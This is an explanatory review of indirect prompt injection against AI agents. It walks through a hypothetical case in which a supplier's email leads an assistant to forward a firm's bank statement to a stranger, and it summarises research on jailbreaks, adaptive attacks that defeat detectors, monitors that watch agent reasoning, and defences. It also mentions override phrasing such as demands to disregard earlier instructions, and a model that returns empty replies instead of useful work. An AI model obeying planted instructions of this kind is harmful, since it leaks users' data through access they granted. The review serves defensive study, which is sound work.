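# Harmful instructions in retrieved content: what language models detect and what protects AI agents

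## How text that an agent reads can act as an instruction

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as sending an email, opening a file or running a program. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of its work over many turns and carries out plans in several steps. As it works, the agent reads web pages, emails, files and the outputs of its tools. Material that enters its work this way, and that its user did not write, is called retrieved content. Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can add to this content, and some people add instructions aimed at the agent.

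Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in retrieved content to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls this agent hijacking. Its examples of the harm are an agent that sends out its user's sensitive data and one that downloads and runs malicious code.

### One stream of text

The weakness comes from the way developers build agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. An ordinary program, called the harness, assembles the model's input from a list of items, including the user's request and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. The harness sends this input to the model, which produces either an answer for the user or a tool call. A tool call is just text that names a tool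 and the values to pass to it. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the earlier input and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model writes an answer, and a single request can take hundreds of passes.

On every pass, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, its own earlier outputs and whatever the tools have brought in. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this input as "a single, continuous stream of text". Labels in the stream, called role tags, mark which part came from the user and which from a tool. The provider's software inserts these tags and breaks up imitations that a user types in. The tags support the instruction hierarchy, the rule that developer instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in retrieved content.

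However, the model learns this rule in training, and no separate mechanism applies it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database engine can be built to keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far.

### A supplier's email, from start to finish

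Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm uses an assistant with tools for reading the mailbox, searching the firm's files and sending email. She asks for a summary of this week's emails from suppliers. The model first outputs a call to the mailbox tool, and the harness fetches six emails and appends them to the model's input. Five are about prices and deliveries. In the sixth, the sender describes a late shipment and then asks whatever assistant is handling the mailbox to forward the firm's latest bank statement to an outside address.

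The input now contains two requests, one from the bookkeeper and one from a stranger. If the model writes the summary and mentions that one sender wants a bank statement, the bookkeeper gets what she asked for and a useful warning. The model may instead write a call to the file search. The harness then runs the search and appends the statement to the input, and the model may next write a call to the mail tool to send the statement to the stranger. The harness sends the email. The model then writes a good summary of the six emails, and the bookkeeper may notice nothing. Every step used access that she had given the assistant, so nobody had to steal a password or break into a computer.

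OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a similar real case, a 2025 email that outside researchers had reported to the company. The email resembled routine correspondence about a staff restructuring and claimed that the assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In tests with one user request, the attack succeeded half the time.

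The wording of the user's request also matters. If the bookkeeper had told the assistant to deal with the emails as it saw fit, forwarding a document could have seemed like part of the task. For this reason, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

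The term "prompt injection" is older than most agents. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside showed that a model told to translate a text would obey a command inside that text. Developers at the time built applications by joining their own prompt to whatever the user typed, so a user could override the developer's instructions. This kind of attack, in which the attacker is the user, is called direct injection.

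Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can steer an application without using it, by planting text in outside material that the application will retrieve. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built for testing. The text can sit on a public page until a search retrieves it, or arrive by email, and it can be invisible to a human reader. In one of their scenarios, an email assistant reads an instruction, looks up personal data and sends it out. In another, an email assistant passes the injected text on to more mailboxes, as a computer worm would.

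A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, is an input with which the user gets a model to break its own safety rules, for instance to obtain directions for making a weapon. Willison (2024) objected that people kept using the two terms interchangeably. By his definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text have been joined.

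Forwarding a bank statement is ordinary office work, so a model with flawless rules against dangerous content would have no reason to refuse the supplier's request. The request is a problem because of who is making it. Good resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of good resistance to injection.

### Recognising, refraining and being able to act

Discussions of agent security often conflate three questions that have different answers: whether the model recognises that the instruction did not come from its user, whether it follows the instruction, and whether the instructed action could have succeeded at all.

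Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can recognize an attack. It can spot a familiar attack, or it can perceive that the words are in a part of the input with no authority to give orders. New phrasing can defeat the first method but would not defeat the second, if models could use it reliably. The wording of an email is also not always enough to identify an attack. Suppliers make legitimate requests every day, and whether the assistant should act on one depends on what the bookkeeper asked for. OpenAI compares filtering out well-developed attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

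A model can recognise a harmful instruction and still follow it. It might call the sixth email suspicious when someone asks about it directly, yet forward the statement in the middle of a long task. A model can also ignore the request without identifying anything as hostile, because the summary it is writing does not require it. A test that only counts forwarded statements would score that model as secure.

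The third question concerns the surrounding software. An assistant with no tool for sending mail cannot forward a bank statement, even if the email has misled it. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because training leads the agent to refuse. For the rest, it uses a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. A statistic would count both a refusal by the model and a transfer blocked by Safe Url as failed attacks, but only the refusal is evidence about the model's judgement.

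Some attacks don't require the agent to take any unusual action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied sellers who plant instructions in the material about their own product, so that a personal assistant uses what it knows about the user to argue for the product. The assistant stays within its ordinary permissions, and the user makes the final choice. In the environment with the largest effect, the share of simulated users who authorised the seller's product rose by 77.4 percentage points on average. Real people may be harder to sway, but the result shows that restricting an agent's actions through permissions doesn't prevent it from giving harmful advice.

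### Four places for protection

Protection can come from the prompt, the model's training, a guardrail or external enforcement. David C mentions all four and emphasizes external enforcement most.

In the prompt, the developer can tell the model to treat emails as material to report on, and can mark where each email begins and ends. This takes little effort, but the instructions and markers are more text in the same stream as the emails, and the model may give them the wrong weight. The developer can also train the model by rewarding it for keeping to the user's task when retrieved content conflicts with that task. Both methods protect the agent only by changing what the model outputs.

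A guardrail is a separate model or filter that inspects inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can flag or block them. In the bookkeeper's office, it could check the sixth email before the assistant reads it, or the outgoing message before the harness sends it. The outgoing check can look for a bank statement addressed to a stranger instead of having to judge the intent of incoming text. If the guardrail is itself a language model, the text it inspects can mislead it too.

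External enforcement uses ordinary software outside the model to limit what an agent can do, through permissions, network rules, or a sandbox (a closed-off area where a program can run without touching anything else). For example, the firm might let the assistant send mail only to addresses in the firm's own directory, a limit that holds whatever the model outputs. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, so an agent summarizing emails would not get a tool for sending them.

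A rule can appear as text in an agent's prompt and also be enforced by software, and the two are easy to confuse. In Bolin's account, Codex's prompt describes its sandbox, including which folders the model may write to and when it should ask for permission, but the sandbox itself enforces the restrictions. The sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user adds from other sources run outside it and need their own protection.

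Requiring human confirmation is a form of external enforcement, because software blocks the action until somebody agrees, but the protection is only as good as that person's attention.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses a common setup for agent tests, run in a public test environment called AgentDojo. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with an injection task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

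An attack's success rate depends on the whole set-up, not only on the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The rate also depends on how researchers judge success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a success rate of 96.0% for one family of jailbreaks when they counted any answer without refusal phrases as a success, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing.

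The number of attempts needs stating every time. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent of one another, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39% over 100 attempts and more than 99% over 1,000. An attacker who can send emails for almost nothing may therefore be content with a success rate that looks negligible in a single trial.

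Real attempts are not independent, so actual success rates can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Some tasks and some models' weak spots are much easier to exploit than others. If attacks succeed one time in ten on 5% of an agent's tasks and never on the other 95%, the average success rate is again 0.5%. But after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, rather than the 39% the formula predicts. Published success rates also rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would have predicted about 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

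Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) based a method on this unevenness in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, which studies jailbreaks. They assumed that each harmful request has its own probability of success, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. This is far slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula. The ranking of attack methods can therefore change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a method that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth.

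The other departure favours the attacker, who can learn from each failure and improve the next attempt. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to get past a particular defence. Static tests don't measure this, because they use a fixed set of attacks written before the defence was known. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for a 2024 Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. A low attack success rate on a static test therefore shows that a system withstands known attacks, but not that it would withstand adaptive ones. However, David C points out that failed tool calls can reveal an attack to an operator who is monitoring the system while the attacker is still refining it.

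None of these figures means much without knowing whether the agent still does its job. An assistant that refuses to open the mailbox has an attack success rate of zero but is useless to the bookkeeper. Task completion, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly, therefore belongs beside every security figure, both with and without an attack. For detectors, the equivalent is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. Even a low false-positive rate can be a nuisance. If one email in 1,000 is hostile, a detector that catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about eleven false alarms for every real one, and staff who see that ratio for a month will probably stop reading the alarms.

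Two systems with the same security score can also treat the user very differently. The security vendor Reco found nearly identical safety scores for two Anthropic models in its own tests. Opus 4.8 usually explained what was wrong with the injected instruction and declined it, while Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time. In the bookkeeper's case, an empty response would mean that the agent didn't send the bank statement, but also didn't provide a summary or a warning.

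## Arguments from theory about separating instructions from data

SQL injection is an attack on databases that resembles prompt injection, and it has a reliable fix. Many websites build commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, from text that visitors type into forms. If the website's program pastes that text directly into a command, a visitor can type characters that end the data early and then add commands of their own. The database then runs those commands, which may reveal or delete its records.

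Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with blanks in it, and the program sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database fixes the structure of the command without using that text, so it treats even a well-formed command from the visitor as data, such as a name or an address.

### Why the database cure does not carry over

David C argues that a language model has no equivalent of the blanks. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. A database would store that line like any other text, but a language model predicts its next token from the recruiter's request and the candidate's line together. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully mitigated. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security group OWASP,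 gave much the same diagnosis at a conference in mid-2026, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older problem, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The bookkeeper's assistant is one because it can open the firm's bank statements, which the supplier can't, and the supplier's email gets it to fetch one. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model has to infer whose request it is from the text, so David C calls it "inherently confusable".

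He therefore recommends limiting what a confused model can do. One rule he likes, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the firm's files once it opened the supplier's email.

### The same sentence can be legitimate or hostile

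A filter that sees only the text of an instruction can't always tell whether an assistant should follow it. Suppose a bookkeeper's AI assistant reads an email that says, "Please send the latest bank statement to this address." The assistant should not comply if a supplier wrote the email and the bookkeeper only wanted a summary of her mail. It should comply if the firm's auditor wrote it and she had told the assistant to give the auditor whatever he needed.

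Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested models on 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. The sender claimed in one version that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply, and in the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. They gave each email to a model with a user request for either replies or just a summary.

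When the user had asked for replies, Llama 3.3 70B correctly sent them over 97% of the time. When the user had asked only for a summary, it still replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of those that didn't. The false claim made little difference, and the larger problem was that the model often went beyond the user's request. A version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The system prompt told both models to send emails without asking first whenever this was appropriate, which probably raised all four figures. Even so, the results suggest that training a model to resist typical injections doesn't teach it what its user has authorised.

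Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain such failures with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The auditor and the supplier ask for the same document, but they are different recipients, and only the auditor has the bookkeeper's permission.

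They also prove a trade-off. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but the action is appropriate in one, while in the other an attacker has faked the appearance of the first. The agent therefore acts with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

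The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, but whether one does depends on what the agent can check. If the firm's software can confirm that the email came from the auditor, the agent can tell a forged request from a genuine one. Asking the bookkeeper would also let the agent tell them apart.

### A definition and a score

To measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, researchers first had to define what that means. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, describe a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They add a short extra task x, called a probe, to one input or the other, and compare the results. The separation score is

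sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

where D measures how different the two distributions of outputs are, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would behave the same wherever the probe was, and would score zero. A model that carried out the probe only when it was part of the instruction would score high.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes whose answers contain a telltale word. In one example, the model has to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the probe. Among the probes that the model carries out when they are given as instructions, the practical score is the share that it doesn't carry out when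 they are in the data.

On 9,160 such cases, nine models from 2023 and 2024, all now obsolete, scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special measures. Further training raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their success rate at carrying out probes that really were instructions fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

The probes are harmless, so the score measures a general confusion between instructions and data, which attackers can exploit, rather than how often attacks succeed. It also covers only single exchanges in which the model should never follow instructions in the data. If the bookkeeper tells her assistant to handle routine requests in her mailbox, the assistant must act on what other people have written in order to obey her.

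### What filters cannot guarantee

If the model can't reliably separate instructions from data, a developer might filter its inputs or outputs. Several theorems limit what such filters can guarantee.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that judge text by its meaning. Models can read and write programs, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property, so no filter can correctly judge every program by what it would do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point out that malware detection is hard in practice anyway. Malware scanners are still useful despite their mistakes, so the comparison supports modest expectations of filters more than it supports abandoning them.

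Glukhov and colleagues' other theorem applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can re-encode its answer on request, that the recipient may be able to decode it, and that the filter lacks information about which codes the recipient can read. It also requires the filter to treat a forbidden text as forbidden in any code the recipient can read. Any innocent-looking text might then encode a forbidden one, so the filter must allow everything or block everything. The conclusion depends on how strict this requirement is. A filter that blocks only what is probably harmful can still do some good, though it offers no guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

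In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from ordinary prompts. Filters usually have less computing power than the model they protect, since a check on every email has to use little computing power. The proof assumes that the filter can't see inside the model, that ordinary prompts are varied enough, and that some calculations can't be sped up, a common assumption in cryptography. A companion theorem shows that a model's harmful answers can look safe to every efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, provided that harm is itself hard to judge.

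These theorems show that such models can exist, but they don't show that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues designed a model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That precedent is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it doesn't help estimate how often a filter will fail.

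Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved, with a computer-checked proof, that no rewriter can have all three of the following properties:

- it leaves safe prompts unchanged;
- it treats similar prompts similarly, in the mathematical sense of being continuous;
- it makes every result safe.

The proof assumes that prompts form a connected space, with no gap between safe and unsafe ones. If a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to the border, the rewriter leaves each of them unchanged. By continuity, it also leaves the prompt on the border unchanged, and that prompt isn't strictly safe. Since a prompt exactly on the border isn't very dangerous, Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises beyond the border to show that clearly unsafe prompts also get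 through. They also state that the theorem doesn't cover changes to training, human review or filters that reject prompts. It therefore doesn't apply to a guardrail that simply withholds the supplier's email.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, apply a similar argument to the model itself. Suppose someone tries to tell from a model's internal state whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guess is wrong with probability

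½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of internal states and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable. At the model's entrance, overlap is certain, because a word starts out with the same internal representation wherever it appears. In later layers, which also take account of position and context, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains.

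They add that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. So training can't guarantee correct behaviour on new wording, though the model may still behave correctly. In their own small test, two open models refused the harmful request under all five types of attack, although the attacks changed the wording of the replies. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to systems in which outside software decides which actions to allow.

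### When a low error rate is enough

These theorems all concern guarantees, and none predicts how many real hostile emails will succeed. A developer can fairly argue that a low enough error rate may be acceptable, since locks and spam filters also fail sometimes.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the scale. Suppose one in every 10,000 malicious emails gets an assistant to forward a bank statement, and a firm receives 20 such emails a year. The firm can expect to lose one statement every 500 years, and might reasonably accept that. A company that supplies the same assistant to a million such firms can expect 2,000 losses a year. The harm from each failure also matters. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

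The calculation also assumes a fixed error rate, but adaptive attacks can raise it. The theorems suggest that there are often inputs a defence gets wrong, but they don't show how much effort it takes to find them. The effort is manageable for some existing detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks that used feedback from the detector succeeded more than 90% of the time against three well-known products.

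### Marking data inside the model

Some researchers are trying to build a separation between instructions and data into language models. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Normally, a word has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this by rotating the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees. The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't change which tokens are rotated by typing a tag into an email.

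They then trained six open models on ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks, and compared them with versions that used text markers and a written explanation of which part was data. The rotation raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, mostly without making the models less useful. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a benchmark of instructions hidden in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another benchmark. One of the older models became slightly more vulnerable to a third set of attacks.

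A further experiment suggests that the rotation itself was responsible. When the researchers gave the injected words ordinary embeddings, the model followed them almost twice as often. How the data is marked also matters. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned set of numbers to each data embedding instead of rotating it, and on average it barely improved resistance to indirect injections in the same tests. With ISE, the difference between instructions and data was perfectly clear at the model's input but faded in later layers, while the rotation preserved it better.

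Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation that their theorem calls for. However, ASIDE applies the mark only at the input. Instructions and data then pass through the same layers, and nothing forces the model to treat them differently, which is consistent with the fact that some attacks still succeed. The experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, single exchanges and standard benchmarks. An agent that takes hundreds of steps, facing an attacker who knows about the rotation, would be a much harder test.

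Later work intervenes deeper in the model. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports greater robustness from learned gates on attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of a model's input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists other possibilities, including blocks of data that the model can't execute and attention that accounts for where text came from. The survey aims for a model that can learn from untrusted text without letting that text change the model's goals or permissions.

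Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that this goal suits every agent. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that processes refunds has to let a genuine approval affect what it does. Marking the email as data would show the agent that the claim came from outside, but the agent would still need a way to check whether the approval was real.

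## Tests of recognition: can models tell that a text contains a hostile instruction?

A model can avoid carrying out an injected instruction without noticing anything wrong, so studies of recognition have to test for it directly. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, the first benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which measured only whether models followed the instructions. The researchers placed instructions in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and solutions to programming problems, then gave 25 models ordinary tasks that involved reading this material. The attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, and 31.0% of the time against GPT-4, the most capable model in the test. Models with higher user ratings tended to be more vulnerable (correlation 0.64).

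All of these models are now obsolete, but later studies took up a question raised by the benchmark. Yi and colleagues suggested that models might be unable to tell information from instructions, or might not know that they should ignore instructions in outside material. Attack success rates can't distinguish between these explanations. The weaker models' lower rates also don't show that they had better judgement. Yi and colleagues suspect that the more capable models did worse because they were better at following instructions of any kind.

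### Two kinds of error

A detector can miss a hostile document or flag a harmless one. Most detectors produce a score, and the developer sets the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks but usually causes more false alarms, and a detector that flagged every document would catch every attack.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, measured both kinds of error. They took 900 documents each from two question-answering collections, SQuAD, which consists of fluent paragraphs, and TriviaQA, which contains web page text with stray headings and menu items. At the beginning, middle or end of each document, they inserted instructions to display a link, advertise a product or praise a politician. Some attacks were only the bare instruction, and others added wording to make it more persuasive, such as a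 demand to disregard earlier instructions or a fake answer that made the user's task look finished.

The table shows the averages over all attack types and positions.

| Detector | SQuAD: attacks caught | SQuAD: clean documents flagged | TriviaQA: attacks caught | TriviaQA: clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, asked directly | 78.7% | 2.6% | 93.7% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, asked directly | 42.5% | 0.7% | 53.4% | 34.3% |
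| Protect AI's detector | 23.2% | 0.0% | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 92.8% | 0.0% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| DeBERTa, trained by Chen and colleagues on SQuAD | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 12.4% |

Llama 3's apparently good result on TriviaQA is misleading because it also flagged three-quarters of the clean documents. Protect AI's detector, a small model built to find direct injections, missed almost every attack except those that told the model to disregard earlier instructions, which suggests that it had learned to recognize a typical phrase.

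The detector that Chen and colleagues trained caught nearly every attack, including styles absent from its training data. It was less reliable on unfamiliar harmless text. After training on SQuAD, it flagged 12.4% of clean TriviaQA documents, while a version trained on TriviaQA flagged 0.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to TriviaQA's less fluent text. Some of that text also contains real instructions. One of their examples, a hotel's web page, includes a leftover search-box line telling the visitor to keep typing.

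Detectors trained on documents with injections only at the start, or only at the end, did much worse when the instruction was somewhere else.

### Reading a model's internal state

A model's internal calculations may contain information about a document that its answers don't reflect. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses those calculations to build a detector called InstructDetector. It runs a document through Llama 3.1 8B and records a hidden state and a set of gradients from the model's middle layers. The hidden state, taken at the last token, is a list of numbers that reflects the text up to that point. The gradients measure how changes to parts of the model would affect the likelihood of the reply "Sure", which fits an instruction much better than an encyclopaedia article. A small classifier then learned to tell documents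 with instructions from documents without them, using 100 examples of each.

InstructDetector was right 99.6% of the time on Wikipedia articles with instructions from the collection used in training. It was right 96.9% of the time on news articles with instructions from BIPIA, neither of which was used in training. TaskTracker, an earlier detector of the same general kind, was right 89.5% of the time on this unfamiliar material. When Wen and colleagues used InstructDetector to screen the documents in BIPIA, the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 33.6% to 0.12%.

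However, accuracy combines false positives and false negatives. If half the news articles were clean, an accuracy of 96.9% is compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to 6.2%. The clean documents were encyclopaedia and news articles, which rarely tell the reader to do anything. InstructDetector looks for instructions, whether or not they are hostile, and a bookkeeper's mailbox contains many harmless ones, such as a supplier's request for payment by Friday or a colleague's request for a file.

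Internal-state detectors can also miss malicious messages because of ordinary typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a detector on messages from 29 public datasets, covering direct and indirect injections, jailbreaks, scams and other harmful requests. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, it caught 97.4% of malicious messages. David and colleagues then made about three small changes to each message that kept its meaning, such as a mistyped letter or a misplaced capital, and the detection rate fell to 85.4%.

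The detector reads the model's internal state only at the end of the message. A typo changes that state sharply at the mistyped word, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens, so typos near the end do the most damage. David and colleagues added a short, fixed piece of text after the message, in a separate copy that doesn't affect the model's reply, and read the state there instead. This reduced the loss from 12.0 percentage points to 0.6. Detectors that read the whole message were little affected by a few typos near the end, but lost about 4 to 17 points when every second word contained a typo.

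David and colleagues found a larger problem, even in text without typos. When they left a whole dataset out of training and tested the detectors on it, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%. Good results on new examples from the training datasets can therefore overstate how well a detector will do on other data.

The same caution applies to *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* by Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), who ran nine open models as banking agents and trained a detector on each model's internal state. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detectors caught between 86% and 100% of the runs in which the agent had followed an injection. But the training and test runs used the same four types of attack, so the results don't show how well the detectors would handle other types.

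### General-purpose models as detectors

A general-purpose model can be asked, without further training, whether a document contains a hidden instruction. In Wen and colleagues' tests, this gave the right answer only 45% to 57% of the time, and adding worked examples to the question barely helped. Further training on the task raised accuracy to between 92% and 99%. The information needed for detection was therefore available to the model, but simply asking was not enough to get reliable answers.

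Those tests, like Chen and colleagues', used small models from around 2024. Zhu and colleagues got a similarly poor result in 2026 when they added a language model as a judge to three of their banking agents. The attack success rate went from 97.4% to 100% for one agent, from 81.9% to 83.9% for another, and from 99.7% to 99.1% for the third. All three agents ran on small open models, so this is weak evidence about what the best current models can do.

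Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested much stronger models in a related role. They replayed tasks to the point where an agent had just read an injected instruction, then let the agent continue from there several times. Other models acted as monitors, reading part of the agent's reasoning and predicting whether it would carry out the instruction. Jia and colleagues compared these predictions with an estimate of the best possible predictions from the same text. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that didn't reason before answering fell clearly short of this limit in all 15 comparisons. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning fell clearly short in only 3 of 18.

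The researchers told these monitors which instruction to look for. Another monitor, without that help, simulated what the agent might do next, and a judge model then compared those actions with the user's request and the text the agent had read. With GPT-5 as the judge, this monitor never fell significantly short of the limit. A strong current model can apparently recognise a hijacking when given the request, the retrieved text and the likely actions together. Each check requires several extra runs of the agent. Every task in the experiment contained an injection, so the experiment didn't measure the false-positive rate for ordinary documents.

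### False alarms when attacks are rare

Detectors sometimes flag harmless text, an error researchers call over-defence or over-flagging. The NotInject test set measures this error using harmless text that looks like an instruction. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Voluntary Servitude* that Lakera Guard, a widely known commercial detector, flagged 8% of genuine customer reviews, while Protect AI's detector flagged none.

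The earlier mailbox example, with eleven false alarms for each real one, assumed that one email in 1,000 was hostile. The ratio gets worse as attacks become rarer. Let b be the share of documents that are hostile, t the share of hostile documents that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. The number of false alarms for each true one is

f(1 − b) / (t b).

Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile documents but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million documents, it would catch 95 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That is about 105 false alarms for every true one.

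Even a detector that caught every hostile document would raise 100 false alarms for each true one. To bring that down to one false alarm per true one, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate about a hundredfold, to roughly one harmless document in 10,500. Most of the tests above used too few harmless documents to measure a rate that low. Chen and colleagues had 900 in each collection, so a detector that flagged none of them could still flag one in 1,000 in actual use.

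The true share of hostile documents varies. Zendel and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injected instructions on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 1,050 false alarms for each hostile document it caught. If an attacker sends dozens of emails to one firm, hostile documents become far more common in that firm's mailbox, but the firm can't know this in advance.

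A developer can limit the work by having staff review only the documents that the detector is unsure about, but the staff would then never see attacks that it confidently marks as safe. Zendel and colleagues cite Biswas's *Confidently Wrong* (2026) for the finding that detectors are nearly certain when they wrongly classify unfamiliar kinds of attack as safe.

False alarms do less harm if the system cuts out only the suspicious part and lets the agent read the rest. Chen and colleagues tried this with a detector that judged each sentence separately and removed those it flagged, and with a model trained to find the injected passage and delete it. Against Llama 3 8B, removing flagged sentences reduced the success rate of bare instructions at the end of a document from 46.9% to 3.1%. It was less effective against attacks that made the user's task look finished, whose success rate fell from 75.8%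 to 14.4%. The deletion model did better with instructions at the end of a document, but often missed them elsewhere.

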